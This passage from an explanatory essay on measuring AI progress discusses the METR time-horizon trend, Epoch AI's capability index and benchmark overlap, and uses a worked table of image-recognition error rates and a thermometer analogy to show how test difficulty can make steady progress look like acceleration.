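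The dates fit neither explanation perfectly. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start of the faster trend in time horizons at February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September. Several models without built-in reasoning are also on the faster trend. So reasoning models can't be the whole cause, but other improvements in the models could have begun earlier.

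An acceleration in mathematics and programming seems likely, since the combined mathematics score and the time horizons both show it. It is much less clear how far the acceleration extends beyond these subjects. Epoch AI warns that computers can check answers in both, which makes them easy targets for reinforcement learning. The three measures also overlap in content. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that 20 benchmarks with the same trend may amount to only about three independent results, and doubts that combining many benchmarks cancels out their distortions.

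The choice of benchmarks also affects today's rankings. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest index score, 166, and leads on mathematics but not on software engineering. If the index included more software benchmarks, the model's lead would probably shrink.

### Mistakes and visual ability

The index is a poor guide to image recognition because few of its benchmarks involve pictures. GeoBench, one of the few that do, tests whether a model can tell what country a photograph comes from. Google's Gemini models did better on it than their overall capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse. Some models from the two families showed the opposite pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Lewis adds that Epoch AI ignores vision benchmarks when it scores models that can't process images. Two models with the same index score may therefore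 differ greatly in their ability to recognise what is in a picture.

Error rates on images are easier to interpret than index points, but they also depend on the test. In the next table, an invented system improves by the same amount on the capability scale every year. It takes two tests with the same slope, one with easy photographs and one with photographs 3 units harder.

| Year | Error rate, easy photographs | Error rate, hard photographs |
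|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 46% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 29% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 9% |

On the easy photographs, errors halve every year. On the hard ones, the halving time falls from 1.5 years to about 1.3 and then 1.1. A researcher who saw only the hard test might conclude that progress was accelerating, even though the system improves at a constant rate by design. The gap between the tests is realistic. In NIST's 2018 results, Microsoft's face recognition program missed 1.2% of police photographs and 34.4% of unconstrained ones at the same search setting, a difference of about 3.8 in log-odds.

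A halved error rate also doesn't show that a program has become twice as good at recognition. Suppose half of its errors on a test come from dim webcam pictures. Solving only that problem would halve the error rate, but the program would be no better with side views or old photographs.

Temperature once posed a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in exactly the same way as they warm, so thermometers based on them disagree slightly. Physicists eventually found a scale that doesn't depend on the liquid, but only after theory and instruments had improved together over a long period. Researchers have no comparable theory of visual ability that they could use to decide which test has the right units.

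For many practical purposes, it is enough to count errors without measuring the program's ability. If a passport gate rejects 0.5% of genuine travellers instead of 1%, it turns away 50,000 fewer people out of every 10 million. But the count fully measures the benefit only if all the mistakes matter equally. In breast cancer screening they don't, because missing a tumour that is spreading does far more harm than missing one that would never have caused symptoms.
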